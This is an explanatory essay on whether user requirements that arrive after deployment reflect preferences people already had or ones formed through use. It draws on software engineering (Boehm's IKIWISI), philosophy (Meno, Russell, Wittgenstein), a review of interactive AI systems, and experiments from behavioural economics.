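# Do Requirements Voiced After Deployment Reveal Existing Preferences or Create New Ones?

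## What the question is and where it comes from

People who commission a system often say what they want from it only after they have used it. For example, a clinic manager asks for a daily report on appointments with twelve fields, including the patient's name, the clinician, and whether the patient turned up. She gets exactly that report, works with it for a week, and then asks for one with four fields. Did she want four fields all along, or did using the report change what she wanted?

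The example is invented, and nothing at the clinic changes during the week. There is no new rule on record-keeping, no new booking software and no new boss. Such changes are left out on purpose because new circumstances often give people new wants, which would be enough to explain her second request. Without them, three explanations remain.

She may have preferred a four-field report from the start and been unable to say so. Perhaps she knew she wanted to check the report quickly each morning and get on with her day, but had never put that in terms of fields. Or perhaps the analyst asked her to list everything useful, and her list was a poor description of the report she would find useful. A latent preference is one that a person had before encountering the system but had not stated or could not state.

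She may instead have learned a fact about the report. She thought she could read twelve columns in a minute and found that they took her ten. She wanted a fast and reliable view of the day on both Mondays, and only her belief about how to get it changed. On this account, she already wanted what the four fields give her, but her preference for the fields themselves is new.

Alternatively, using the report may have formed the preference. In that case, she had no ranking of four fields against twelve before that week, spoken or unspoken. She formed one as she skipped columns and got annoyed by them, and a different first draft (a chart, say, or seven fields) might have led her to a different one. A preference that forms during an encounter or in response to a question is called a constructed preference.

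Real cases will often mix these answers. The manager could dislike clutter from the start, learn that the room number is never any use to her, and grow attached to seeing the missed appointments at the top. The answers still differ in what they imply about the first day. If the preference was latent, a skilled interviewer could in principle have drawn it out before anyone wrote code. If she only lacked a fact, somebody could have told her and saved her the week. If use formed the preference, no question could have drawn it out beforehand, though a question might have formed some other preference early. This makes the matter hard to settle, because any way of checking what she wanted on the first day might also cause her to start wanting something.

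### Preferences, requirements and ways of asking

A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, either in a given respect or overall. The manager can prefer the twelve-field report for completeness and the four-field report overall without contradicting herself.

A requirement, by contrast, is a condition that a system must meet to satisfy the people it is for. *The System Development Process*, written by a committee for the US National Academies, quotes the dictionary definition, something "claimed or asked for by right and authority", and advises project teams to talk of goals or objectives instead, because people find goals easier to negotiate. In the dictionary sense, a requirement does not exist until somebody makes the claim, so the clinic manager's requirement for four fields came into being when she voiced it. The question is whether she already had the preference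 behind it.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express preferences, such as having them choose, rate, name a price or comment on a prototype (a rough working version of a system). The analyst's first interview with the manager was an elicitation, and so was asking her a week later whether she would change anything. The word suggests drawing out preferences that people already have, which is one of the points in dispute. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic present the view that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, based on experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings.

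Economists and psychologists also separate stated preferences, which people report in words, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. The twelve-field request was a stated preference. If a log of the manager's week showed that she only ever opened four columns, that would be evidence of a revealed one. The log would not prove that her first request was a mistake, because her behaviour late in the week shows what she preferred by then and not whether she had preferred it before. Choices also reveal a ranking only among the available options, and she had only one report all week. So a gap between what people say and what they do does not show which preference is older.

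### "I'll know it when I see it"

The usual slogan for requirements that arrive late, "I know it when I see it", comes from an American obscenity case. Ohio had charged Nico Jacobellis with obscenity for showing *Les Amants*, a film by the French director Louis Malle, and in 1964 the US Supreme Court found that the film was not obscene. *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes the short concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that made the case famous. Stewart held that the state could punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define it and doubted whether he could ever succeed "in intelligibly doing so". "But I know it when I see it", he wrote in a passage reprinted in UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, adding that this film was not hard-core pornography.

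Stewart was claiming that he could recognize a thing without being able to define it. He was classifying a film, not saying what he would like, and he wrote as though the category's boundary had been fixed before he watched it. That is the latent picture in a pure form. Outsiders can't verify his claim, since a judge who made up his standard film by film could have written the same sentence in good faith. The Court's clerks seem to have sensed this. In an anecdote from Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's *The Brethren*, which UMKC also reprints, they called out his phrase in the dark while the justices watched films that were exhibits in obscenity appeals.

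Nine years later, in *Miller v. California*, five justices agreed on explicit criteria: the material must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, a law must specifically describe that conduct, and the work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest and lack serious value. This may not be the definition that Stewart had been unable to give, since he was not among the five, and a test that a majority can agree on need not match what any one member had been recognizing. The same difficulty arises whenever a group writes down what its members "meant all along".

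By about 2000 the phrase had an acronym in software engineering, IKIWISI, and its best-known user there was Barry Boehm of the University of Southern California. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000), Boehm contrasts his own time with the "good old days", when engineers settled requirements before they designed, costed or programmed anything. He names three developments that had disrupted this order: users who know it when they see it, commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components, and the speed at which information technology was changing. He lists the users and the speed of change separately, and the clinic example also separates them, by keeping the clinic unchanged.

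Boehm's fuller account, in *Spiral Development* (2000), concerns the waterfall model, in which a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code. He argues that the model works only if people can know the requirements before building the system, which they generally cannot do for new interactive systems. He writes that users asked what screen layout they need for a new decision-support system will generally answer, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it". His remedy is to develop prototype, requirements and design side by side.

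It is hard to say which of the three answers Boehm had in mind, and he had little need to choose. "Not knowable in advance" applies to users who have a preference but cannot put it into words, users who lack a fact they can learn only from the running system, and users who have no preference yet. In each case the engineer builds something and shows it to the user, so the slogan could spread through the profession without anyone settling what it meant.

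One of Boehm's stories looks like a case of learning a fact. In the early 1980s a large government organization hired TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on user surveys and a rough performance analysis, the two parties wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customized design could respond that quickly. It would need more than 25 super-minicomputers to store data in anticipation of each user's queries, at an estimated cost of nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype and found in testing that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

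The most natural reading is that the users wanted a system that did not keep them waiting, and nobody knew until the prototype how long a wait they would tolerate. But the story is equally consistent with the prototype having made four seconds feel normal to people who would have rejected it on paper. Boehm, who had worked at TRW, tells the story in a few paragraphs to make a point about contracts, and he does not say how the testers questioned users. The National Academies committee repeats the one-second example but cites Boehm, so it is not a second case.

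*WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000), a report on Boehm's negotiation software, comes closer to denying that there is anything to find. A paper in it by Boehm, Paul Gruenbacher and Robert Briggs begins with the claim that no complete set of requirements is "waiting to be discovered" when a project starts. They argue that requirements emerge because users, customers, managers and developers each bring vague and inconsistent statements and have to negotiate. This differs from the constructed view because it could be true even if each of them had a definite preference from the outset. In the same way, the price of a house does not exist until buyer and seller agree on it, although each may already know exactly how far they would go. The point about negotiation does not apply to the clinic manager, who is one person.

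The same paper has a better parallel to her week. Librarians at the university negotiated the requirements for digital library systems with teams of students. In the first year they negotiated before there was a prototype, and once they saw one, they wanted to redo all the negotiations. Here, seeing the system does seem to have prompted the new requests. Boehm and his co-authors concluded that negotiation should not come before the prototype, but they left open whether the librarians had recognized an old wish or acquired a new one. The field's vocabulary is ambiguous too. The National Academies committee recommends "incremental discovery of emergent human-system requirements", where "discovery" implies that the requirements already existed and "emergent" implies that they did not.

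The phrase is bad news for developers under any of these readings. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Risk reduction through prototyping*, begins with a business analyst asking Sharon, who represents the buyers in a purchasing department, what she wants to do with a new system for tracking chemicals. Sharon can't describe it but says she will know it when she sees it. According to the chapter, business analysts dread this answer because the team then has to guess, and the users reject the guess. The answer also implies that the user has a fixed standard, but she may not, a problem the chapter's opening does not raise. If she does, each rejected version rules something out and the guessing should end. If each version also changes what she wants, the guessing may end somewhere that depends on where it started, or may not end.

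### The three umpires

In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the disagreement with a story about three baseball umpires explaining how they call each pitch a ball or a strike. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says they are nothing until he calls them. In *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, remarks from a 2006 session in his honour, the speaker credits Tversky with comparing preferences to the third umpire's claim that balls and strikes "ain't nothing till I call 'em".

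Each umpire represents a view of what people do when they say what they value. The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents the view that values exist and people perceive them with some error. On this view, the clinic manager had her preference on the first day but misread it, and her request for four fields is a better reading of the same preference. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their values directly. The manager could have known that she valued a quick start to the day and still been wrong about how long twelve columns take to read, so this view explains her second request by the fact she learned. If pitches are nothing until the umpire calls them, her value came into being when somebody asked for it, or when she sat down with the report and had to react.

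The comparison is weak in a way that favours the last umpire. A pitch crosses the plate at some height whether or not anyone calls it, and the rules define which heights count. The umpire who says "nothing till I call 'em" is right about authority, because the pitch has no standing in the game until the umpire rules. A requirement works the same way, since it binds nobody until someone with the right to ask for it does so. It is much less clear whether a preference does. No rule book defines what the manager ought to want from her report, so an observer who doubts her call has nothing independent to check it against. She can also reverse it next week, which an umpire cannot do.

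The answer matters to anyone building an AI agent, meaning software that acts on a person's behalf with some discretion. If the manager's preference for four fields already exists, the agent's task is to find it by asking good questions or watching what she reads, and her later satisfaction is fair evidence that it succeeded. If the agent's first draft helps to form the preference, her satisfaction may show only that she has come to like what it gave her.

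## What it means to want something before being able to say it

The claim that the clinic manager wanted four fields before she asked for them is partly a claim about what she would have done in other circumstances. It implies that she would have settled on four fields however someone had prompted her to think about the report. This suggests a test that compares all the encounters that would leave her knowing the same facts about the same options. The analyst might show her the four-field report before the twelve-field report, or after it. He might ask which columns she would keep, or which she would drop. Her preference was latent if she would rank the options the same way after every one of these encounters.

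A constructed preference fails this test because her ranking would depend on how she arrived at it. If she saw the short report first, she would prefer it. If she saw the long one first, she would ask the analyst to keep it and add a filter. She might hold either view firmly and give good reasons for it.

An indeterminate preference doesn't count as one the user already had, because she has no ranking even after learning all the facts, although she is not indifferent. In either state, she tells the analyst that she can't choose between, say, a table and a chart. The analyst can distinguish the two by making the chart slightly easier to read. If she was indifferent, this should be enough to make her prefer the chart, so if she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. If the analyst insists on an answer, her preference may become a constructed one, because an answer she gives under pressure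 can become the ranking she holds.

The condition about information matters a lot. Suppose she is timed reading twelve columns in one demonstration but not in another. If she then prefers different reports, it is probably because she learned a fact in only one demonstration, so the difference is not evidence that her preference was constructed. Order can also convey information. She may reasonably guess that the analyst recommends the report she sees first, so a careful tester would tell her that he chose the order by tossing a coin. Even then, her first week can't be repeated, so experimenters have to give different people different demonstrations or orders and compare the groups. They can only infer what happened in any one person's case.

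### Accepting and coming to accept

One can easily argue that every preference is latent. Whatever the manager came to prefer, she was already disposed on the first day to come to prefer it in those circumstances, so the week only brought out a preference she already had. If this argument works, no preference is ever constructed, and the distinction between latent and constructed preferences is empty.

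Treating whatever a person would come to accept as something she already wants confuses two dispositions. A window pane is fragile before anyone throws a stone at it, whereas sand would become fragile only if somebody melted it into glass. Similarly, the manager may have been disposed to accept the four-field report on the first day, if the analyst had shown it to her and explained it. Or she may only have been disposed to come to accept it, in which case she would have shrugged at it on the first day and said yes after a week of skipping columns. If this disposition to change counted as a preference, nobody could ever be talked into anything. A man who drives home from a showroom in a car he had never thought of buying would have wanted it all along, because he was always disposed to give in to that salesman.

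The philosopher Peter Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), gives an example of a pure disposition to accept. He would like to travel to Paris from far away within ten minutes and at little cost. He does nothing about it because he knows it is impossible, but if somebody made him a credible offer, he would smile and say yes without anything about him having to change first.

The same-information test can usually distinguish an existing preference from one acquired later, because what people come to accept tends to depend on how they were led to it. With a different salesman, or a different opening from the same one, the man might have gone home on the bus. The test is less reliable when every route leads to the same preference. Perhaps anyone who works with twelve columns for long enough comes to hate them, whichever report they saw first. The preference for fewer columns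 would then appear in every ordering, although nobody had it on the first day.

The remedy is to include short encounters in the comparison. If the manager would rank four fields above twelve after a ten-minute demonstration as well as after a week, she was disposed to accept the short report from the start. If she would do so only after the week, the week seems to have changed her. A defender of the latent view can reply that the week gave her information that no demonstration could, such as what it is like to face twelve columns with a full waiting room. It is hard to say whether that counts as information, and the test can't settle the question because it depends on some view of what information is.

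### Does recognition prove that the want was there?

People who say "I'll know it when I see it" rely on another kind of evidence, the moment of recognition. The manager sees the four-field report and says, "This is the one." We naturally assume she must have had something in mind to recognize it by.

This puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he will search for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To prove it, he asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the side, which gives four times the area. He then tries a side one and a half times as long, which gives two and a quarter times the area. Finally, he agrees that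 the square built on the diagonal of the original is the one they are looking for.

Readers of the *Meno* have long complained that Socrates draws the diagonal himself and only asks the boy to agree, roughly as an analyst does with a prototype. The complaint matters less in geometry than it would at the clinic. The square on the diagonal has twice the area of the original square, whoever draws it, so a different questioner with different figures would lead the boy to the same answer. He passes the same-information test because of a fact about squares, which need not involve his memory. No such fact guarantees that two analysts would lead the manager to the same report.

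A more modest answer to Meno is that people can have a standard they can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, quote the line to explain why a user may recognize a satisfactory result without being able to state what makes it so. Some designers take the same view of their clients. Intille, Kukla and Ma, in *Eliciting user preferences using image-based experience sampling and reflection*, write that users often know more than they say even in several interviews, and they propose a method for people to learn about their own preferences. They illustrate it only with a storyboard about redesigning a home, which doesn't show that the preferences were there to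 be learned.

Tacit knowledge shows that a person can have a standard she cannot state, but not that she had one in any given case. People sometimes like things for which they had no standard. Someone can hear a tune for the first time and feel that it is exactly right, and nobody supposes that he already had the tune in mind. This may feel just like recognition, so the manager's sincere "that's the one" is weak evidence that the preference existed the week before.

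### Wanting as whatever ends the discomfort

On one account of desire, Meno's puzzle does not arise, because wanting a thing requires no knowledge of it. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell rejects the ordinary view that a desire is an attitude towards something a person imagines, and starts instead with animals. A hungry animal grows restless, goes where it has often found food, sniffs about, eats, and then perhaps lies down to sleep. Russell calls such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. It tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The cycle's purpose is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

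Russell thinks the same definitions fit people, who differ from animals mainly in also having beliefs about what they desire. Discomfort drives them to act, but they may be quite wrong about what will relieve it, "since only experience can show what causes a discomfort to cease". He expects few mistakes about hunger, because everyone has experienced what relieves it, and many about sexual desire in people who have never satisfied it.

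On this account, the manager wanted four fields from the start. Something bothered her each morning until she got the four-field report, and the twelve-field report had not helped. Her first request reflected a mistaken belief about what she wanted. This is about the strongest version of the latent view, since it holds that her later relief determines what she wanted earlier.

But Russell also observes that believing one desires a thing tends to produce a real desire for it. His example is a man whose vanity has suffered because a woman jilted him. He wants revenge, but he is too proud to admit how badly he is hurt and thinks himself too civilized for vengeance. He feels restless without knowing why, decides that he wants to travel round the world, and goes. The wish to travel is real, since it leads him to make the trip, but Russell calls it secondary, and satisfying it does not bring him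 peace. He finds the East disappointing unless he hears that the woman has been jilted in turn, and then he finds the tropical islands delightful.

An analyst who asks the manager on the first day what she wants may lead her to believe that she wants twelve fields, and then she really does want them, in Russell's secondary sense. By Russell's test, a desire was secondary if the person is still restless after getting what she asked for. The twelve-field report fits that description. The four-field report is still an open case, because if she asks for another change a month later, her second request may have been secondary too.

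Ludwig Wittgenstein thought this approach was mistaken. In his example, a man wants to eat an apple but loses his appetite when somebody punches him in the stomach. On Russell's definition, the man had wanted the punch. In *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Nicholas Griffin (2015) traces the remark to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks* and finds little doubt that Russell was the target, though Wittgenstein doesn't name him. Griffin also points out that Russell had used nearly the same argument in 1913 to criticize William James's theory of knowledge. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar where the dog had also fallen. He finds the dog, but nobody would say that he had known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, but it would be absurd to conclude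 that Russell had wanted to fall.

The obvious repair is to say that a desire is for whatever *tends* to end behaviour of that kind, since searches for apples do not tend to end with a punch. Griffin replies that this assumes we can already tell which behaviour is apple-seeking, and an explanation of what a desire is for cannot assume that. The same problem arises at the clinic. If we class the manager's sighing over her screen as report-improving behaviour, a shorter report tends to end it. If we class it with everything that tired managers do on Monday mornings, a holiday would also tend to end it, as would an assistant who read the report for her.

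Baumann separates three things that Russell's definition runs together. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about. A person is satisfied when she feels pleased or relieved by what happens. And a desire can simply cease, as it does when someone gives up hope of getting spaghetti carbonara today. Fulfillment and satisfaction can each occur without the other. Annie may get the ham sandwich she wants and still be hungry, or get a cheese sandwich instead and find that it suits her better than ham would have. Baumann thinks Russell could handle the punch example by requiring pleasure that results from what the person did about her discomfort. He does not think Russell can repair the deeper fault, which is the definition's failure to account for the fact that a desire for an apple is about apples whether or not the person ever gets one or is pleased by it.

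The distinction between a desire ceasing and being satisfied is useful to anyone who builds systems. Users stop asking for changes when a system suits them, but also when they have got used to it, given up, or found a spreadsheet that does the job. A team makes Russell's mistake if it takes a month without requests as proof that it found what people wanted.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein holds that saying one would like an apple is not predicting that an apple will remove some unpleasant feeling. He asks whether people know what they long for before they get it, and answers, "If I have learned to talk, then I do know." He allows that people also say they don't know what they wish for, but treats this as a different use of the word. He also imagines someone who is sent for a yellow flower and defends the one he brings by saying that it gave him a feeling of satisfaction.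 The reply is that nobody sent him for the flower that would give him that feeling. Similarly, an analyst's delight with his own design does not show that it is what was asked for.

On Wittgenstein's account, the manager wanted twelve fields on the first Monday, and the clinic's analyst fulfilled her wish without satisfying her. A week later she wanted four. Russell would say she wanted four throughout. Wittgenstein seems right on the main point, that relief does not show what a person wanted earlier. But his account makes it hard to describe the familiar fact that she was mistaken in some way and found out. Baumann's compromise helps. A rational person who believes she wants something also believes that having it would satisfy her, which is why "I want an apple, but it won't satisfy me" sounds odd. People find out over time what satisfies them, and they come to want things for that reason.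 So the manager's wish for four fields could be new, although the fact about her that makes four fields satisfying is old.

Neither philosopher asks whether she would have been content with a different report if the week had gone differently. Her relief shows only that this week's events led to a report she was content with.

### Three gaps in what users ask for

People who design interactive AI systems have to make assumptions about what users want but haven't said. Ram and colleagues examined 198 papers, each presenting such a system for open-ended work such as writing, coding or design. They found nearly all of the papers by searching eleven human-computer interaction research venues, covering January 2016 to August 2026. For each system they recorded, among other things, the assumptions built into the design about details the user has left out, which they call gaps.

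A gap is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would do. Sonora, a program that builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken commands, picks a volume and position for each sound if the user gives none, and the user can change them afterwards. Narrative Motion Blocks, an animation tool, turns the quantities that a prompt leaves open into sliders. GUM, which observes what people do on their computers, makes a guess with a confidence estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. At the clinic, the shade of the header row is probably underconstrained, because the manager does not mind which shade is used and has no preference that would emerge later.

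An *underexpressed* gap, the simplest form of latent preference, is one where the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to state the criteria, so Gensors, a tool for setting up visual sensors, accepts example images instead. VIVID writes four versions of a teaching dialogue, and the instructor picks the one that best matches what she intended. This works only if one of the four matches her intention. DiLogics, which automates tasks on web pages, proposes an interpretation when it is uncertain and asks the user to confirm or correct it. Other systems ask a series of questions, choosing each one based on the last answer. The manager has an underexpressed gap if she always meant to look at missed appointments first but never said so.

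The third kind, *indeterminate*, covers users who care about the answer but don't have one yet. Ram and colleagues say that such a user, when shown alternatives, would accept some and reject others, "forming the missing condition in the process". ImaginationVellum gives designers without a fixed concept a canvas for sketches and images, and uses what they pick to generate the next round of pictures. PersonaFlow simulates a panel of experts on a research topic, and the experts the user keeps shape the idea from then on. CASEbot asks open questions until a user's vague health worry becomes a structured experiment she can run on herself. The manager belongs here if she had no view on the first day of how much a daily report should contain and formed one while skipping columns.

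The last two kinds differ in the same way as accepting something and coming to accept it. A user who would reject the same alternatives in any order already has the standard, even if she first notices it while rejecting them. She belongs to the other kind only if she forms the standard "in the process", and a designer watching her click cannot tell which kind she is.

The manager's actual first request fits none of the three kinds. She listed twelve fields, so she left no gap about fields, and the problem was in something she did specify. The three kinds would apply if she had asked for "a useful daily report". They don't cover someone who states a complete requirement based on a false belief, such as that she can read twelve columns in a minute.

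Ram and colleagues find that designers respond differently to the three gaps. They mostly offer more possibilities to users with no settled target, break the request into parts where the target is broad, and check or repair the interpretation where the target is settled. But in most cases of each kind, the system first produces a candidate or some other intermediate representation and asks the user to react to it. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how large these majorities are. It attributes the pattern partly to generative models, which can produce something to show users with little effort. As a result, the reviewers think, designers rely on recognition even when users already know what they want and could have said so.

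So when a user rejects a candidate, she may be correcting the system's guess about an answer she already has in mind, or the rejection may help her form one. Designers decide in advance which of these a rejection will count as, and the software treats it that way. The review's coders recorded the assumptions behind each design, because a paper describing a system does not reveal its users' state of mind. They report that underconstrained and indeterminate gaps make up a large part of the collection. This is evidence that designers often think their users have not made up their minds, but not much evidence of how often the designers are right.

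The reviewers also go further than their evidence. When a system offers options and the user selects one, they write, "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." This is plausible, but they argue it from how such designs work and report no experiment on it. Even if true, it wouldn't show that the preference was constructed, because the user learns different things about what she could have from different sets of candidates. The manager who has seen a chart knows that a chart is possible. To find out whether her preference already existed, one would have to show her the same candidates in another way.

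Ram and colleagues also warn of "induced" intents, citing earlier work on a virtual-reality design tool. After repeatedly accepting a system's suggestions, people can come to believe that its idea was their own. Such a person would sincerely say that the result was what she had in mind, so her testimony is even weaker evidence than the philosophers' examples suggest. Few of the systems record who contributed what, but CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design problems, marks each part of the emerging intent as the user's or the system's. With a record like that, the manager could look up whether she or the analyst first mentioned putting missed appointments at the top, but not whether she would have thought of it without him.

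## Learning through use what one already wanted

The strongest argument that experience reveals existing preferences starts from the clinic manager's mistake about how fast she reads twelve columns. How much she values a report depends on both her beliefs about it and her priorities, so using the report can correct a belief and change her request without changing her priorities.

### Beliefs and weights

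Suppose the manager scores each report from 0 to 10 on just two attributes, ease of reading and detail. She also gives each attribute a weight, which is how much one point on it adds to a report's value for her. Her weights are 2 for ease and 1 for detail, so a report's value is twice its ease score plus its detail score.

Before she has used either report, she expects the long one to score 8 for ease and 9 for detail, and the short one to score 9 and 4. The long report is worth 25 to her and the short one 22, so she asks for the long one. After a week she learns that the long report scores 3 for ease. Its value drops to 15, and she asks for the short report, although her weights have not changed. Any ease score below 6.5 would have had the same effect.

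Now suppose that she reads the columns as quickly as she expected, so her scores stay the same, but a week of skimming the report between patients has made ease matter far more to her. She now gives ease a weight of 6 and detail a weight of 1. The long report is worth 57 and the short one 58, so she again asks for the short one. With these scores, she prefers the short report once ease counts more than five times as much as detail.

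| | Long report | Short report |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday (weights 2 and 1) | 2 × 8 + 1 × 9 = 25 | 2 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 22 |
| New belief about ease, same weights | 2 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 15 | 2 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 22 |
| Same beliefs, new weights (6 and 1) | 6 × 8 + 1 × 9 = 57 | 6 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 58 |

Her request for four fields is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from it which change took place. He might find out by making a further offer. Suppose he lays out the twelve fields better, and she tries the result and scores it 7 for ease and 9 for detail. If she still has her old weights, it is worth 23 against the short report's 22, and she takes it. If she has the new weights, it is worth 51 against 58, and she turns it down. Analysts rarely make this second offer, because by then the user has what she asked for.

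On the first Monday the manager had to guess how much a slow report would bother her, and she could be wrong about that, as she could about her reading speed. If it was always going to bother her a great deal, raising the weight from 2 to 6 corrects a mistake about herself. If the week made her impatient, her preference has changed. So new beliefs about the report are good evidence for the discovery account, but new weights are not clear evidence against it.

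### Products with too many features

The clinic example has a close counterpart in consumer research. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) ran three studies of how people weigh a product's capability (what it can do) against its usability (how easy it is to use). The participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News, who judged or used web-based products such as digital players.

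In one study, participants expected extra features to make a product more capable but harder to use, yet experts and novices alike favoured the products with more features. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* mentions that participants in one of the studies initially leaned towards a video player with 21 features over one with seven. In another study, participants chose the features of their own product and expected each addition to make it somewhat harder to use.

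The last study compared evaluations of the same products before and after use. The products had few, a moderate number or many features. Before use, 66 percent of participants preferred the model with the most features, and after use 56 percent preferred a simpler one, according to the Smith School (2006), the University of Maryland business school where the research took place. These are shares of a group, so they don't show how many individuals would have switched.

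Thompson and colleagues describe this as a change in how people weigh capability and usability, though it looks like people learning that their player is hard to use. They report that capability counts for more before use than after, and usability for less. Their participants also knew from the start that features make a product harder to use, so they didn't simply learn that fact through use. A defender of the discovery account could reply that they knew it only in the abstract and underestimated how much a clumsy menu would annoy them. That is plausible, and it would make their first weights bad guesses. But the studies don't rule out that handling an awkward product temporarily made usability matter more, or that the weights would have shifted back once people had mastered the controls.

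Thompson and colleagues used these results to build a mathematical model of how many features a firm should include. In the model, the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers is too high, because it lowers the value of those customers over time. The more a firm cares about future sales, the fewer features it should offer. They also recommend longer product trials, which would help whether trials reveal what buyers want or change it.

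### Plott's hypothesis

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott (1996) proposes the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has coherent preferences but does not necessarily act on them at first. He argues that people discover their own attitudes to risk, for instance, much as they discover other facts about their surroundings. Plott was responding to the many experiments psychologists had collected in which people chose inconsistently. Economists, he observes, have mostly taken no interest in what goes on inside people's heads, because they study choices in settings such as markets and committees.

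Plott describes this in three stages. When a task is new, people choose purposefully but shortsightedly, and the biases that psychologists study affect their choices. With practice, feedback and enough at stake, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect what they want. Finally, they start to take into account that other people are choosing rationally too, which matters in a market, where the best bid depends on what others will do. This last stage doesn't apply to the manager, since nobody else's choices affect her report. On his account, her first request belongs to the first stage, and her second is closer to a considered choice.

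Plott claims that everyone has a consistent set of preferences beneath their errors, and that experience under the right conditions leads people to discover it. This is a much stronger claim than the arithmetic above needs, which assumes only that the manager's two weights stayed the same for a week while her belief changed. If Plott is right, psychology explains the early deviations, and the economist's model of rational choice explains where people end up.

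If the claim is right, inconsistencies should fade with experience. The inconsistency economists have tested most often concerns buying and selling. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, published in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Economists call this tendency to value things more once one owns them the endowment effect.

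In 2003 the economist John List reported that the most experienced dealers in a working market did not show the effect. *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (List 2004) extended the test to more than 375 people in a well-functioning marketplace. The inexperienced participants behaved roughly in line with prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory in which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Those with intense market experience behaved largely as standard economics predicts. They also seemed to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar situations, which suggests they had learned more than how to trade one kind of good.

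Experienced traders might have been different to begin with. Someone who hates parting with things is unlikely to become a dealer, so the market could be selecting people without the endowment effect rather than curing anyone of it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) addressed this by giving people market experience himself. The result supported the view that experience alone can remove the anomaly, and it is the best evidence for Plott's side. It shows that experience makes people more consistent, but people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. If somebody who valued the mug at $3 as a buyer and $7 as a seller settles on a single figure, that doesn't show the figure was her value all along.

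### Whether the market reveals the value or sets it

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), grant that anomalies tend to disappear as people take part in repeated markets, and offer two competing explanations. People may learn to act on their underlying preferences, or their preferences may adjust in response to the prices they see, which they call the shaping hypothesis.

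It is hard to tell whether experience reveals existing preferences or creates new ones, because a trader's buying and selling prices can converge in either case. Suppose she would sell a mug for $7 and buy one for $3, and after each round moves both figures halfway towards the last market price. If the market price is $5, her figures become $6 and $4, then $5.50 and $4.50. The gap falls from $4 to $2 to $1, as it would if she were discovering a true value of $5. If the market price is $9, her figures become $8 and $6, then $8.50 and $7.50. The gap shrinks at the same rate, but her figures approach $9. An experimenter who measured only the gap would get the same result in both cases.

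On the discovery account, the price a buyer happens to see should not affect how much she ends up valuing a mug, unless she learns something about the mug from it. This is the same-information test applied to a market. The test is cleaner with a gamble whose odds and prizes everybody knows, because the price then adds no information about the gamble, though it is still evidence of what other people would pay.

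Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tried to separate the effect of price cues from that of market discipline, in which traders lose from their mistakes and learn to avoid them. They used markets that gave people an incentive to state their true valuations. When they manipulated the prices that people expected, individual valuations and the market price both moved systematically. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a market simply uncovers values that existed before it opened. It doesn't show that traders had no prior values, since a person could have a rough value and still drift from it.

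Other anomalies have also persisted more than the endowment effect. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2009), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, controlled for factors that earlier work had neglected and confirmed that the gap between buying and selling values shrinks in repeated markets. Preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, did not shrink. Loomes and colleagues also examined market prices, and concluded that their results cast doubt on a further defence of Plott's view, that most traders may stay confused as long as the few whose bids set the price are not. List himself reported in 2002 that professional sports card dealers still showed a "more is less" effect, in which adding something to a bundle lowers the value people put on it.

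The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*. They ran two experiments on whether repeated auctions cure preference reversals. With what they call "just enough" exposure, the usual pattern disappeared, but as the auctions continued, the opposite pattern appeared. An experimenter who stopped when the usual pattern had disappeared would have concluded that the market had brought out people's real preferences, when their valuations were still changing and would later become inconsistent in the opposite direction.

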